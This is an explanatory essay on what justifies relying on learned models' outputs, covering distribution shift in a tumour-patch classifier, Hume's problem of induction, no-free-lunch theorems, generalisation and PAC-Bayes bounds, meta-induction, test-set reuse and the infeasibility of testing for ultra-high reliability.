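# Trust in the outputs of learned models: guarantees before use and monitoring during use

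## What would a guarantee about a learned model's outputs be?

A learned model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to data. Spam filters, speech recognisers, chatbots and the programs that read medical scans are all learned models. Nobody wrote down the rules they use to turn inputs into outputs, so nobody can check an output against those rules, and most users judge a model by its past performance. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have looked for a firmer basis for trust, both before and during use. An advance guarantee is a claim about a model's outputs that someone establishes, under stated assumptions, before anyone uses those outputs. A monitor is a procedure that watches inputs, outputs or errors during use and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. People disagree about how far guarantees can go without monitors, partly because they use the word "guarantee"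 loosely.

### Written programs and learned ones

A program's specification is a precise statement of the property the program must have. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the specification is that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each no smaller than the one before. A mathematician can prove that the programmer's instructions meet this specification for every possible list. Real programs have bugs, and a specification can misstate what the user wanted, but the instructions and the specification are both written down, so one can be checked against the other.

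Suppose a hospital laboratory wants software to find breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. A technician stains a thin slice of tissue and scans the slide, and the software marks each small square patch of the scan as "tumour" or "no tumour". Nobody can write a specification for this task in terms of pixel values. Developers instead have a large set of patches, each with a label giving the correct answer, which here comes from pathologists' annotations. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, includes 455,954 such patches from five hospitals, each 96 by 96 pixels. A patch is labelled as tumour if its central square of 32 by 32 pixels contains any tumour tissue.

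In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from these data in the usual way. They began with a neural network, in effect a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, which turns a patch into a single figure between 0 and 1. A training algorithm ran the patches from three hospitals through the formula 32 at a time, measured the mismatch between the figures and the labels, and adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it. It went through the full set of patches ten times. The result is a file of numbers that anyone can read and a computer will execute exactly, but there is no separate specification to check it against. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that there is also no widely accepted mathematical account of why and when networks of this kind do well on data they were not fitted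 to.

### Where the cases come from

A claim about how the classifier will do on new patches needs a description of where those patches come from. The standard description is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of a patch and its correct label. Common kinds of tissue get more probability than rare ones. Grote and colleagues define the accuracy of a model *f* as the probability that a pair (*X*, *Y*) drawn from the distribution *P* satisfies *f*(*X*) = *Y*. Accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the distribution, so it can change when the distribution changes, even if the model stays the same.

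Cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each is drawn from the same fixed distribution and no draw affects another. A weaker condition, exchangeability, is often enough. Cases are exchangeable when their joint probability is the same in any order. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, since a card that has been dealt cannot turn up again. A hospital also gets exchangeable cases if it shuffles its archive of patches, but not if it takes them in date order and the scanner changed halfway through.

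Test data can easily fail to be independent without anyone noticing. The tissue dataset has a held-out set of 33,560 patches for checking the classifier under familiar conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that these patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Patches from one slide come from the same patient and were stained and scanned together. A good score on the held-out set is therefore evidence about further patches from those 30 slides, but much weaker evidence about patches from a new slide.

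A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of cases on which developers built and tested a model and the distribution of cases it is used on. Koh and colleagues treat the overall distribution as a mixture, *P* = Σ *q*<sub>d</sub>*P*<sub>d</sub>, in which each hospital *d* has its own distribution *P*<sub>d</sub> and contributes a share *q*<sub>d</sub> of the cases. The shares can change, as when a hospital that supplied few of the training slides supplies most of the cases in use, or cases can come from a hospital that had no share in training. In Koh and colleagues' runs on the tissue data, accuracy averaged 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from an unseen one. The classifier that Vadlamani and colleagues trained in 2026 scored 96.6% under familiar conditions, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two hospitals absent from training. Half the patches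 in each set contain tumour, so random guessing would score about 50%.

These figures need care because Koh and colleagues picked datasets on which accuracy fell, and they describe others where a real shift did little harm. They also warn that such a comparison can overstate the effect, because patches from the new hospital might be harder for any model, even one trained there. The main suspected cause, however, is a simple difference in color. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows tissue of the same biological class from different hospitals side by side, and the tiles from one are markedly more purple than those from another.

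Larger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Pathology software now often starts from a foundation model, a large network trained on many slides that developers then adapt to particular tasks. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports an earlier evaluation of ten such models, in which researchers could use the internal representations of all but one to predict which medical centre a sample came from with 93–99% accuracy. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised an index of robustness to such differences from an average of 0.72 to 0.87 across ten models, though some sensitivity remained. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) found that better predictive performance did not guarantee stability when the staining changed.

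### Hume's problem

Someone who expects the classifier to do well next month because it did well last month is making an inductive inference, one from observed cases to unobserved ones, which can fail even when all its premises are true. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies such inferences, for example expecting the next loaf of bread to be nourishing because earlier loaves were. Logic alone cannot justify them, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot justify them either, because any argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle and sets out Hume's argument as a dilemma between these two kinds of reasoning. Hume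 attributed inductive inferences to custom and did not advise anyone to stop making them, and philosophers have since offered many replies to his argument. The same difficulty applies to the laboratory's classifier, since ten thousand correct labels do not entail that the next one will be correct.

### Before use is not the same as a priori

Whether someone establishes a claim before or during use is a separate question from whether the claim is a priori or empirical, though Hume's argument makes the two easy to confuse. A claim is a priori if a person can know it without observing the world, and empirical otherwise. A laboratory has a classifier's test score before the first patient's slide arrives, but the score is empirical because it records what the classifier did on particular patches. Conversely, a mathematician can prove, without observing anything, a bound on how often a monitor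 will raise false alarms, even though the monitor runs during use.

Most statistical guarantees mix the two kinds of evidence. Grote and colleagues point to a family of results of which Hoeffding's inequality is the best known. Fix a model, draw *N* test cases i.i.d. from a distribution, and write down the share the model gets right. Then, for any gap *t*,

P(|success rate − accuracy| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2e<sup>−2*Nt*²</sup>.

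With 5,000 patches and a gap of two percentage points, the right-hand side is 2e<sup>−4</sup>, or about 3.7%. The inequality can be proved a priori for every distribution and every model, however complex, provided the choice of model did not depend on the test cases. But we can only learn empirically whether the patches were drawn in the required way and what the model scored.

The 3.7% describes the procedure before the 5,000 patches are drawn. Once drawn, the patches are either representative or not, and Grote and colleagues stress that an unlucky sample may mislead. The laboratory can claim only that it used a method that seldom goes wrong by that much.

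### The four parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee has a property, an object that has that property, assumptions and a degree of confidence. In ordinary speech, people leave most of these out, as in "This classifier is 95% accurate." The table gives all four for that claim, assuming the classifier labelled 95% of 5,000 test patches correctly.

| Part | What the bare sentence supplies | What a full statement would supply |
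|---|---|---|
| Property | "95% accurate" | The probability of a correct label, averaged over all patches, lies between 93% and 97% |
| Object | "this classifier" | One fixed file of numbers, applied to patches from one named distribution |
| Assumptions | nothing | The test patches were i.i.d. draws from that distribution; nobody used them to build or choose the model; their labels are correct; patches in use come from the same distribution |
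| Degree of confidence | nothing | At least 96%: the method misses by two points or more in under 4% of possible test sets |

The property is an average, so it doesn't show which patches the classifier gets wrong or what mix of cases the average covers. In a laboratory where 5 patches in 100 contain tumour, a program that always answers "no tumour" is 95% accurate but finds no cancer.

It can be hard to pin down what a guarantee covers, because a training recipe and a trained model are different things. The 70.3% that Koh and colleagues report for the unseen hospital is an average over several runs of one recipe, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. A hospital installs the model from a single run, which could score well above or below that average. Other guarantees cover other things, such as an individual output or the software and pathologist working together.

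The last assumption, that patches in use will come from the same distribution as the test patches, differs in kind from the others. An auditor could check whether the test patches were drawn at random, unused during development and correctly labelled, because all of that is in the past. The last assumption concerns patients who have not yet arrived. The inequality does not depend on it, but the laboratory needs it to conclude that a model accurate on the test distribution will be accurate on the laboratory's own patches next month.

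People often confuse confidence with accuracy because both are percentages. An accuracy of 95% allows one wrong label in twenty even if the guarantee holds. A confidence of 96% concerns the chance that the test has misjudged that accuracy. The parts of a guarantee also involve trade-offs, since greater confidence can mean guaranteeing less. A mathematical proof that small changes in brightness cannot alter the label on a given patch would offer certainty, but only that the label stays the same, and the label may be wrong to begin with.

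### Reliance, trust and two opposed answers

The word "trust" implies more than these guarantees can support. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the philosophical literature and describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Patients, for example, rely on a physician's training and also expect the physician to act in their interest. If the physician fails them, they can reasonably feel betrayed, whereas a lamp that fails to light justifies only disappointment. Philosophers disagree about whether it is ever appropriate to trust software in this way. One account the paper discusses drops the moral element and treats trust in an AI system as relying on it without monitoring it. The laboratory can leave the moral question for later. It needs to know whether relying on the classifier's labels is justified, for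 which patches and on what evidence. Here, "trust in a model's outputs" means only such justified reliance.

One answer is that some useful reliance on a model can be justified before the model is used. A hospital can apply Hoeffding's inequality without understanding the network or knowing the distribution of the data. The main condition is random sampling, which the hospital can ensure by drawing test patches at random from its own archive instead of accepting figures from elsewhere. A proof about a fixed file of numbers also stays valid as long as the file doesn't change. On this view, it is enough for the hospital to know, before treating anyone, roughly how many errors to expect and how likely that estimate is to be badly off.

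The opposing answer is that relying on a learned model is always an inductive bet, and that whoever makes it has to keep checking the model. Sceptics who hold this view can accept every theorem and grant that a random draw makes the test patches a fair sample of the archive. They object that the archive contains no future patients, whose slides may involve a new scanner or a new batch of stain. Grote and colleagues partly support this view. They note that statistical learning theory provides no guarantee once the data come from a different distribution, and conclude that neither the technical tools nor the concepts yet exist to provide "clean guarantees" of reliability.

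Defenders of advance guarantees can reply that the same is true of the sorting program, whose proof doesn't help if the computer overheats, yet nobody calls that proof worthless. Stating an assumption openly also tells the hospital what to watch for. The sceptic's best response is that the risks differ in size, since hardware faults are rare and well documented, whereas one classifier's performance fell from 97% to 67% when the hospital changed. But continued checking also relies on induction, because a monitor that compares outputs with correct labels must wait for the labels, and a month without alarms is evidence only about the past. Both camps can accept that if the assumptions hold, the property follows with the stated confidence. They disagree about the last assumption in the table, and about whether anything a hospital does beforehand can secure it well enough to act on.

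## Can learning from data be justified before the data arrive?

People who train a classifier have to choose a learning algorithm, the procedure that turns labelled cases into a model, before they know how well the model will do on new cases. Almost everyone believes that some algorithms are more likely to do well than others. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published mathematical results, now called the no-free-lunch theorems, which seem to show that nobody can defend this belief without assuming something about the world.

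### No free lunch

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the theorems with an example about bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. Each of the other two could still be tasty or not, which leaves four possibilities. The table compares a person who expects the pattern to continue with one who expects the opposite.

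| How the two untried kinds turn out | Correct answers from predicting "not tasty" for both | Correct answers from predicting "tasty" for both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Only one kind is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other kind is tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Predicting that exactly one kind will be tasty also averages one correct answer in two. The general theorem is that, if every possible labelling counts equally, any learning algorithm has an average error of exactly one half on the inputs missing from its training data. In practice, nearly all inputs are missing. A colour patch of 96 by 96 pixels, at the usual 24 bits per pixel, can take 2<sup>221,184</sup> forms, and a training set holds a few hundred thousand of them.

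Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. One of his examples is cross-validation, in which a developer trains several algorithms on part of the data and keeps the one that does best on the rest. By his reasoning, this choice has no more formal justification than keeping the one that does worst.

Critics object that counting every labelling equally amounts to assuming that a fair coin settles each unseen label, whatever the earlier labels were. Nobody can learn anything in such a world, so all algorithms do equally badly there. Wolpert accepted that some algorithms do better in practice, but he thought that anyone who prefers one must first show that real labellings favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weighting needs a defence too, and that Wolpert never supplied one. In *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, the philosopher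 Gerhard Schurz finds that even Wolpert's versions of the theorem that seem to do without equal weighting bring it back through unweighted sums or averages over all possibilities.

A sceptic can also argue without using an average. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) considers learners who guess each digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it. For any method of guessing, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the method's guess, so the method is always wrong. If a computer can run the method, a computer can also generate this sequence, so some other method predicts it perfectly.

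Failures also vastly outnumber successes, where a method succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. After the last mistake, the method's own guesses determine the rest of the sequence, so every success corresponds to some finite opening string. There are only as many such strings as there are whole numbers, but the method fails on uncountably many sequences. Belot's results do not use a probability distribution over sequences, so they do not show that any actual learner will probably fail.

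### Justification relative to a class of functions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no algorithm can succeed everywhere if data are its only input, but they argue that many standard algorithms also take a hypothesis class as input. This is the set of functions the algorithm may choose from. The laboratory's class might be all networks with a certain layout. The simplest algorithm of this kind is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the function in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training cases.

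The algorithm that picks the function with the fewest training errors has a guarantee that holds for every distribution, provided the cases are i.i.d. With a class of a million functions and 10,000 training cases, the expected error of the function it picks is at most 2.6 percentage points above the lowest error in the class. An algorithm that picks the function with the most training errors is guaranteed to come equally close to the highest error in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald know of no condition under which maximising training errors would do better than minimising them with the same class, and they doubt that anyone will find one. The no-free-lunch theorems are consistent with this, because if coin flips settled all the labels, nearly every function in a small class would be wrong about half the time, and the best and worst would differ little.

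This reply defeats the claim that every algorithm is as good as its opposite, but it does not fully answer the sceptic, because the best function in the class may still be poor. Suppose the laboratory's class contained only functions of a patch's average colour. The algorithm would find the best colour rule for the training hospitals, but that rule could fail as soon as the stain changed. The choice of class and the i.i.d. condition both need a justification that this reply does not provide. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that such a justification leads back to earlier inferences with their own assumptions, and soon to Hume's problem in its general form.

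They do see an advantage in a local view of induction. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied to Hume that even if every inductive inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. The laboratory needs tumours to look much the same on next month's slides, but it doesn't need all of nature to be uniform. It can investigate whether the tumours will look the same by checking scanners and stains. Those checks involve further inductions, so the local view makes the problem more manageable but doesn't solve it.

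Neural networks fit this account badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that for deep networks the separation between the algorithm and the class of functions is contentious. The architecture of a large network allows an enormous range of functions, most of them useless, so the choice of architecture explains little about why the trained network does well.

### Paying for the size of the class

A generalisation bound limits how far a model's accuracy on its own training cases can differ from its accuracy on new cases from the same distribution. The laboratory cannot apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the training cases, because the algorithm chose the model for doing well on them. If a million programs label patches by flipping coins, each has about one chance in a million of labelling all 20 training patches correctly, so there is a better than even chance that at least one will.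 An algorithm could pick that program for its perfect training record, but the program would still label only about half of new patches correctly.

The solution is to allow for every function that the algorithm could have picked. The chance that at least one function in a finite class *H* has a gap of *t* or more on *n* cases is no greater than the sum of the individual chances. Hoeffding's inequality limits each of those, so the sum is at most |*H*| · 2e<sup>−2*nt*²</sup>. Setting this limit equal to a permitted failure probability *d* and solving for *t* gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − *d*, every function in *H* satisfies

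|training accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √((ln|*H*| + ln(2/*d*)) / (2*n*)).

Since this holds for all the functions at once, it holds for whichever one the algorithm picks after looking at the data. With a million functions, 10,000 cases and *d* = 0.05, the gap is at most about 3 points. A billion functions would raise this limit only to 3.5 points, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of functions. For the coin-flipping programs and their 20 patches, the limit is 66 points, so a program with a perfect training score could have a true accuracy as low as 34%.

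For neural networks, the formula's limit is too loose to be useful. A network with a million adjustable numbers, or weights, of 32 bits each has 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> possible settings. With 10,000 training cases, the formula gives a limit of about 3,330 percentage points, which rules nothing out because two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points. Reducing the limit to 3 points would take about 12 billion training cases.

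Other measures of a class's size can replace the logarithm, and some of them work for infinite classes. The best known is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. It marks the connection with the bowls of oatmeal. A class that contains every labelling of all eight kinds will fit any six results perfectly and leave the other two completely open. (A developer can avoid counting functions by testing the finished model on held-out cases, but the laboratory then has to collect those cases and keep them out of development.)

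### Short descriptions and noisy weights

The bound above treats every function in the class alike, but the proof does not require this. Before seeing the data, the laboratory can give each function *h* its own share *p*(*h*) of the permitted failure probability, as long as the shares sum to at most 1. The same argument then gives each function its own limit, with ln(1/*p*(*h*)) in place of ln|*H*|, so a larger share gives a tighter limit.

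Compression bounds assign the shares by length of description. The laboratory fixes a code in advance, in which no complete description is the beginning of another, and gives a function with a description of *L* bits the share 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. The limit becomes

√((*L* ln 2 + ln(2/*d*)) / (2*n*)).

Suppose the laboratory trains its million-weight network on 300,000 i.i.d. patches. At the full 32 million bits, the limit on the gap between training and true accuracy is about 610 percentage points. If the laboratory can compress the trained network to 20,000 bits, the limit falls to 15 points, so a training accuracy of 98% would guarantee a true accuracy of at least 83%. This guarantee applies to the compressed network. If compression has changed some of the labels the network assigns, the laboratory must use the compressed version or measure the difference separately.

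PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", replace the single function with a distribution over functions. The laboratory chooses one distribution *P* before training and another, *Q*, afterwards. For instance, *Q* might add random noise to the trained weights each time the network labels a patch. In a common form of the bound, the average gap is at most

√((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/*d*)) / (2*n*)),

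where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*Q*‖*P*) measures how far *Q* has moved from *P*. Specifying every weight to 32 bits makes this divergence huge. But if the network labels patches just as well when its weights are noisy, *Q* can be spread out and the divergence can be much smaller. With a divergence of 5,000 and 300,000 patches, the limit is about 9 points. Here the guarantee belongs to the noisy classifier, averaged over the noise, and not to the fixed file of weights that a hospital would normally install.

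In both cases the theorem is a priori, but its usefulness depends on what training produces. Fewer than 2<sup>20,000</sup> functions have descriptions shorter than 20,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the number of ways to label 300,000 patches. If the labels were random, almost certainly none of these functions would fit them well. Finding a short description that fits is therefore evidence of a real pattern in the distribution that produced the training cases. The laboratory cannot know before training that it will find such a description.

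Compression matters even more for language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. A model with seven billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits, and without compression it would need about 39 billion independent cases just to bring the limit down to 100%. The words in a document depend on one another, so a developer who wants i.i.d. cases has to count each document as one case. The usual training score is also unbounded, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability the model gives to the actual next word approaches zero. Developers can cap the penalty by mixing a little uniform probability into every prediction. The resulting guarantee would cover how well the model predicts text from the same source, not whether its answers are true.

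### The inference that people make

All these bounds apply to new cases from the training distribution. *Human Induction in Machine Learning* (Spelda and Stritecky) divides the use of a learned model into two tiers. On the machine tier, the model generalises from its training data to similar cases, and developers measure its success on test data. On the human tier, people infer that the setting where they will use the model resembles the one where they tested it.

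Spelda and Stritecky call it circular to use learning theory to justify the human inference as well. Suppose a company has installed its tumour software at 40 hospitals and found that the slides at 38 of them were close enough to its test data. It could treat the hospitals as cases and calculate a bound for the next one. But the calculation requires the hospitals to be i.i.d. draws from a fixed distribution that also covers hospitals the company has never visited, which is the uniformity the company wanted to establish.

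They make the same objection to invariant risk minimisation, which trains on data from several settings and tries to keep only the features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. If colour predicts cancer differently at different hospitals, a classifier trained this way might learn to ignore colour. Someone still has to assume that the relations that held across those hospitals will hold at the next one.

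The charge holds against anyone who offers a generalisation bound as proof that the future will resemble the past. It has less force against a hospital that tests a model on random patches from its own archive, because the hospital needs the human inference only for future patients. Other users are worse off because they may never get correct answers to check the model's outputs against. Spelda and Stritecky's examples include astronomers who reconstruct images of distant objects from sparse radio-telescope data, using patterns learned from synthetic or everyday images.

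### Weighting methods by their track record

Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people cannot show their inferences to be reliable without arguing in a circle, but can show that a certain way of choosing among prediction methods is optimal. They take this idea from Schurz, who revises an argument by Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach held that if any method of prediction works, induction will work too. The argument fails because a clairvoyant might predict events that follow no pattern. Schurz therefore applies induction to the methods themselves, an approach he calls meta-induction. If a clairvoyant built up a better record than scientists, a meta-inductivist would start to follow the clairvoyant.

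*Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) describes the procedure as a game. In each round, *m* methods predict the next event with a number between 0 and 1, the event occurs, and each method earns a score between 0 and 1. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the methods' predictions. After *n* rounds, a method with a total score of *S* gets a weight proportional to e<sup>η*S*</sup>, where η = √(8 ln *m* / (*n* + 1)). Suppose ten classifiers have each given a probability of tumour for 100 patches, and the correct labels are now known. Then η is about 0.43, and a classifier whose total score is 10 higher than another's gets about 72 times the weight.

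Copying whichever method has the best record so far would be less safe than averaging the methods' predictions. If two methods always make opposite predictions, and the one the imitator copies always turns out wrong, the imitator is wrong every time even though each method could be right half the time. Averaging prevents this, provided that predictions can take intermediate values and the scoring rule never scores the average prediction worse than the average of the separate scores.

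However the events turn out, the meta-inductivist's average score after *n* rounds falls short of the best method's by at most

1.78 · √(ln *m* / *n*).

Schurz's 2024 paper rounds the constant to 1.77. With ten methods, the shortfall, or regret, is at most 27 points after 100 rounds and 2.7 points after 10,000. The proof does not require i.i.d. or exchangeable events, and it holds even if an opponent chooses each event to make the regret as large as possible. Adaptive conformal inference, a way of adjusting a model's stated uncertainty during use, has a similar guarantee.

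The regret bound justifies using meta-induction before any data arrive, and the no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict it. Those theorems imply that meta-induction, like every other method, scores one half when averaged equally over all sequences of 0s and 1s. The regret bound compares meta-induction with the other methods in the pool on the same sequence, whichever sequence that is, so it offers no protection if the whole pool is bad. If the best of ten classifiers is right 55% of the time, the laboratory knows only that meta-induction will not do much worse than 55%. Schurz accepts this, and adds that when the best available method is barely better than guessing, a sensible person can use it without believing its individual predictions.

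The bound also depends on feedback. Spelda and Stritecky point out that the short-run shortfall can grow when correct answers arrive late. They recommend public leaderboards that record how models perform in actual use as well as on test data, because a meta-inductivist can weigh only published records.

### Objections to Schurz

Schurz needs a second step to get from meta-induction to ordinary induction. Scientific methods that extrapolate from observed patterns have done better so far than clairvoyance or guesswork, so meta-induction now supports using them. This step is empirical, but Schurz argues that it is not circular, because the case for meta-induction does not assume that ordinary induction works.

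Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, thinks that Schurz's argument makes substantial progress toward justifying induction. But he objects that it needs a very strong empirical claim about the past success of science, and that even then it justifies following science only for now. If "for now" means "on present evidence", Schurz can answer that the same is true of every scientific theory. He takes more seriously the complaint that his original game covers only the next event, so he extends the game to events in the distant future and to rearranged sequences of past events. If the winning predictions do not depend on the order of events, in enough games and with a rich enough pool, he thinks people are justified in treating the events as exchangeable. This would support the kind of assumption that learning theory relies on, but only after a long record. Schurz does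 not claim that it can establish laws that hold for all time.

In a follow-up paper on the pool of strategies, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz needs a form of optimality that still holds when new methods join the pool. Schurz says that his results extend to growing pools. Laboratories would need such an extension, since developers keep releasing new classifiers.

The most damaging criticism comes from Bakshi (2025), who in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* accepts the mathematics but disputes the second step. He first asks how to tell which methods are inductive, since their track record can justify induction only once someone has identified them. He then points out that for any inductive method there are others, named after the philosopher Nelson Goodman, that have made the same predictions so far but will make different ones tomorrow.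 Because their track records are identical, meta-induction must weight them equally.

Schurz would exclude such methods from the pool because they take longer to describe. Bakshi replies that preferring simple methods already assumes something about the world, which brings back the circularity. Compression bounds can favour short descriptions without that assumption, but they assume that cases are i.i.d., so Schurz cannot use their argument without giving up his claim to assume nothing about events.

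In the laboratory, a classifier that responds to stain colour and one that responds to cell shape could agree on every slide so far and disagree once a new scanner arrives. Their past scores give no reason to prefer either. If both are in the pool, the weights will shift as labels from the new scanner come in, and the regret bound will still limit the average loss over the whole record, but the patients whose slides are scanned first on the new machine may bear most of that loss.

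## How far do test results support trust in later outputs?

Generalisation bounds are loose for large networks, but a laboratory can avoid relying on them by testing the finished classifier on labelled patches not used in building it.

### The margin around a score

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a score on *N* i.i.d. cases misses the true accuracy by *t* or more. Setting that limit to 5% and solving for *t* gives

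*t* = √(ln 40 / (2*N*)).

With 10,000 patches, *t* is 0.0136. If the classifier labels 9,500 of them correctly, the laboratory can claim with 95% confidence that its accuracy on that distribution is within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. The formula is cautious because it must also hold for classifiers that are right half the time, whose scores vary most. For a classifier that is about 95% accurate, the usual approximation gives a margin of 0.4 points.

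Halving the margin takes four times as many patches, and a Hoeffding margin of 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million. Grote and colleagues point out that testing also competes with training for patches. Those that the laboratory sets aside for the test could have helped it find a better model, but if it used them for training, it would be less sure how good that model is.

### One test set, many models

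Grote and colleagues also warn that a developer can use a test set only once. A developer who tests many models and keeps the best can no longer rely on the 1.4-point margin, because part of that model's score is probably due to luck.

If the developer fixes all the candidates in advance, the margin of error grows by a small amount that is easy to calculate. The permitted 5% chance of error has to cover all the candidates together, so on 10,000 patches the margin grows from 1.4 percentage points for one candidate to 2.3 for 1,000.

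The damage can be much greater when the developer uses the scores to build another model. Suppose 1,000 programs label patches by flipping coins. The developer tests them on the same 10,000 patches, reverses the answers of every program that scored below half, and combines all the programs by majority vote. Each program now agrees with about 50.4% of the test labels, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined model scores about 60% on the test set but is right only half the time on new patches.

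A team can unintentionally do something similar to building this tumour classifier if it keeps each design change that raises the test score and drops the rest. The usual precaution is to make such choices on a separate set of labelled cases and leave the test set alone until the end. If the test result is disappointing and the team revises the classifier, it needs new test patches to get the original margin again.

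### Failures too rare to see

Average accuracy is of little use to someone worried about a rare disaster. If a system runs 10,000 times without failing, Hoeffding's formula shows only that its failure rate is probably below 1.4%. A direct calculation gives a much tighter bound. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup>. When *p* is 3/*n*, this is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

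A run of 3,000 trials without a failure supports a failure rate below 0.1%, and a run of 10,000 supports one below 0.03%. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*.

Under this rule, the most demanding requirements would take impractically long to test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the standard for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But 3/*n* falls to one in a billion only after three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years.

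Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined possible ways around this. They used a target ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average about once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once would cut the average wait for a failure to about 114,000 years, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

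Developers might instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

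Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so versions tend to fail on the same ones. Testing can reveal strong dependence between versions, but it can't show that they are independent enough. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, even though the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than independence would imply.

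Both papers discuss conventional software, but the arithmetic depends only on counting failures, so it applies to learned models too. Many learned models don't need such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A tumour classifier that helps pathologists is similar. The argument matters when lives depend from hour to hour on something a learned model controls, and nothing else would catch the model's mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems that never depend on software to that degree, and report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

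### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know who built a system, by what methods, and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with test results. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and update it on the results.

Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has no useful prior beliefs. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another *t* hours without one is

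*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

After a thousand hours without failure, there is therefore an even chance of a thousand more, and about a 0.1% chance of a million more. An observer with strong prior beliefs can claim much higher reliability, but mostly because of those beliefs. Suppose that before the test an engineer gives a program an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In a simple version of the model, a thousand hours without failure extend that period to 1,001,000 hours. The test adds almost nothing, so the engineer needs some other good reason for the original million.

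A good record with earlier projects may be a reason to trust a new system, but it doesn't justify enough confidence. If a company's last ten systems all met their targets, an observer who started with no opinion would give the eleventh a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, of meeting its target. Even that figure depends on the eleventh system being similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted way to measure similarity between programs.

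No assessor has the evidence to specify a complete prior either, because it assigns probabilities to every possible failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The result is the least favourable answer given by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

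Suppose that before testing, an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to claim that it fails on at most one in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% probability on a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 and 10% on a rate just above one in 10,000, where a system that misses the target is most likely to pass every test. After 10,000 clean demands, the assessor can be about 96% confident in the claim. The 3/*n* rule alone would require 30,000 clean demands for 95% confidence. Prior evidence can save a lot of testing when the target is modest.

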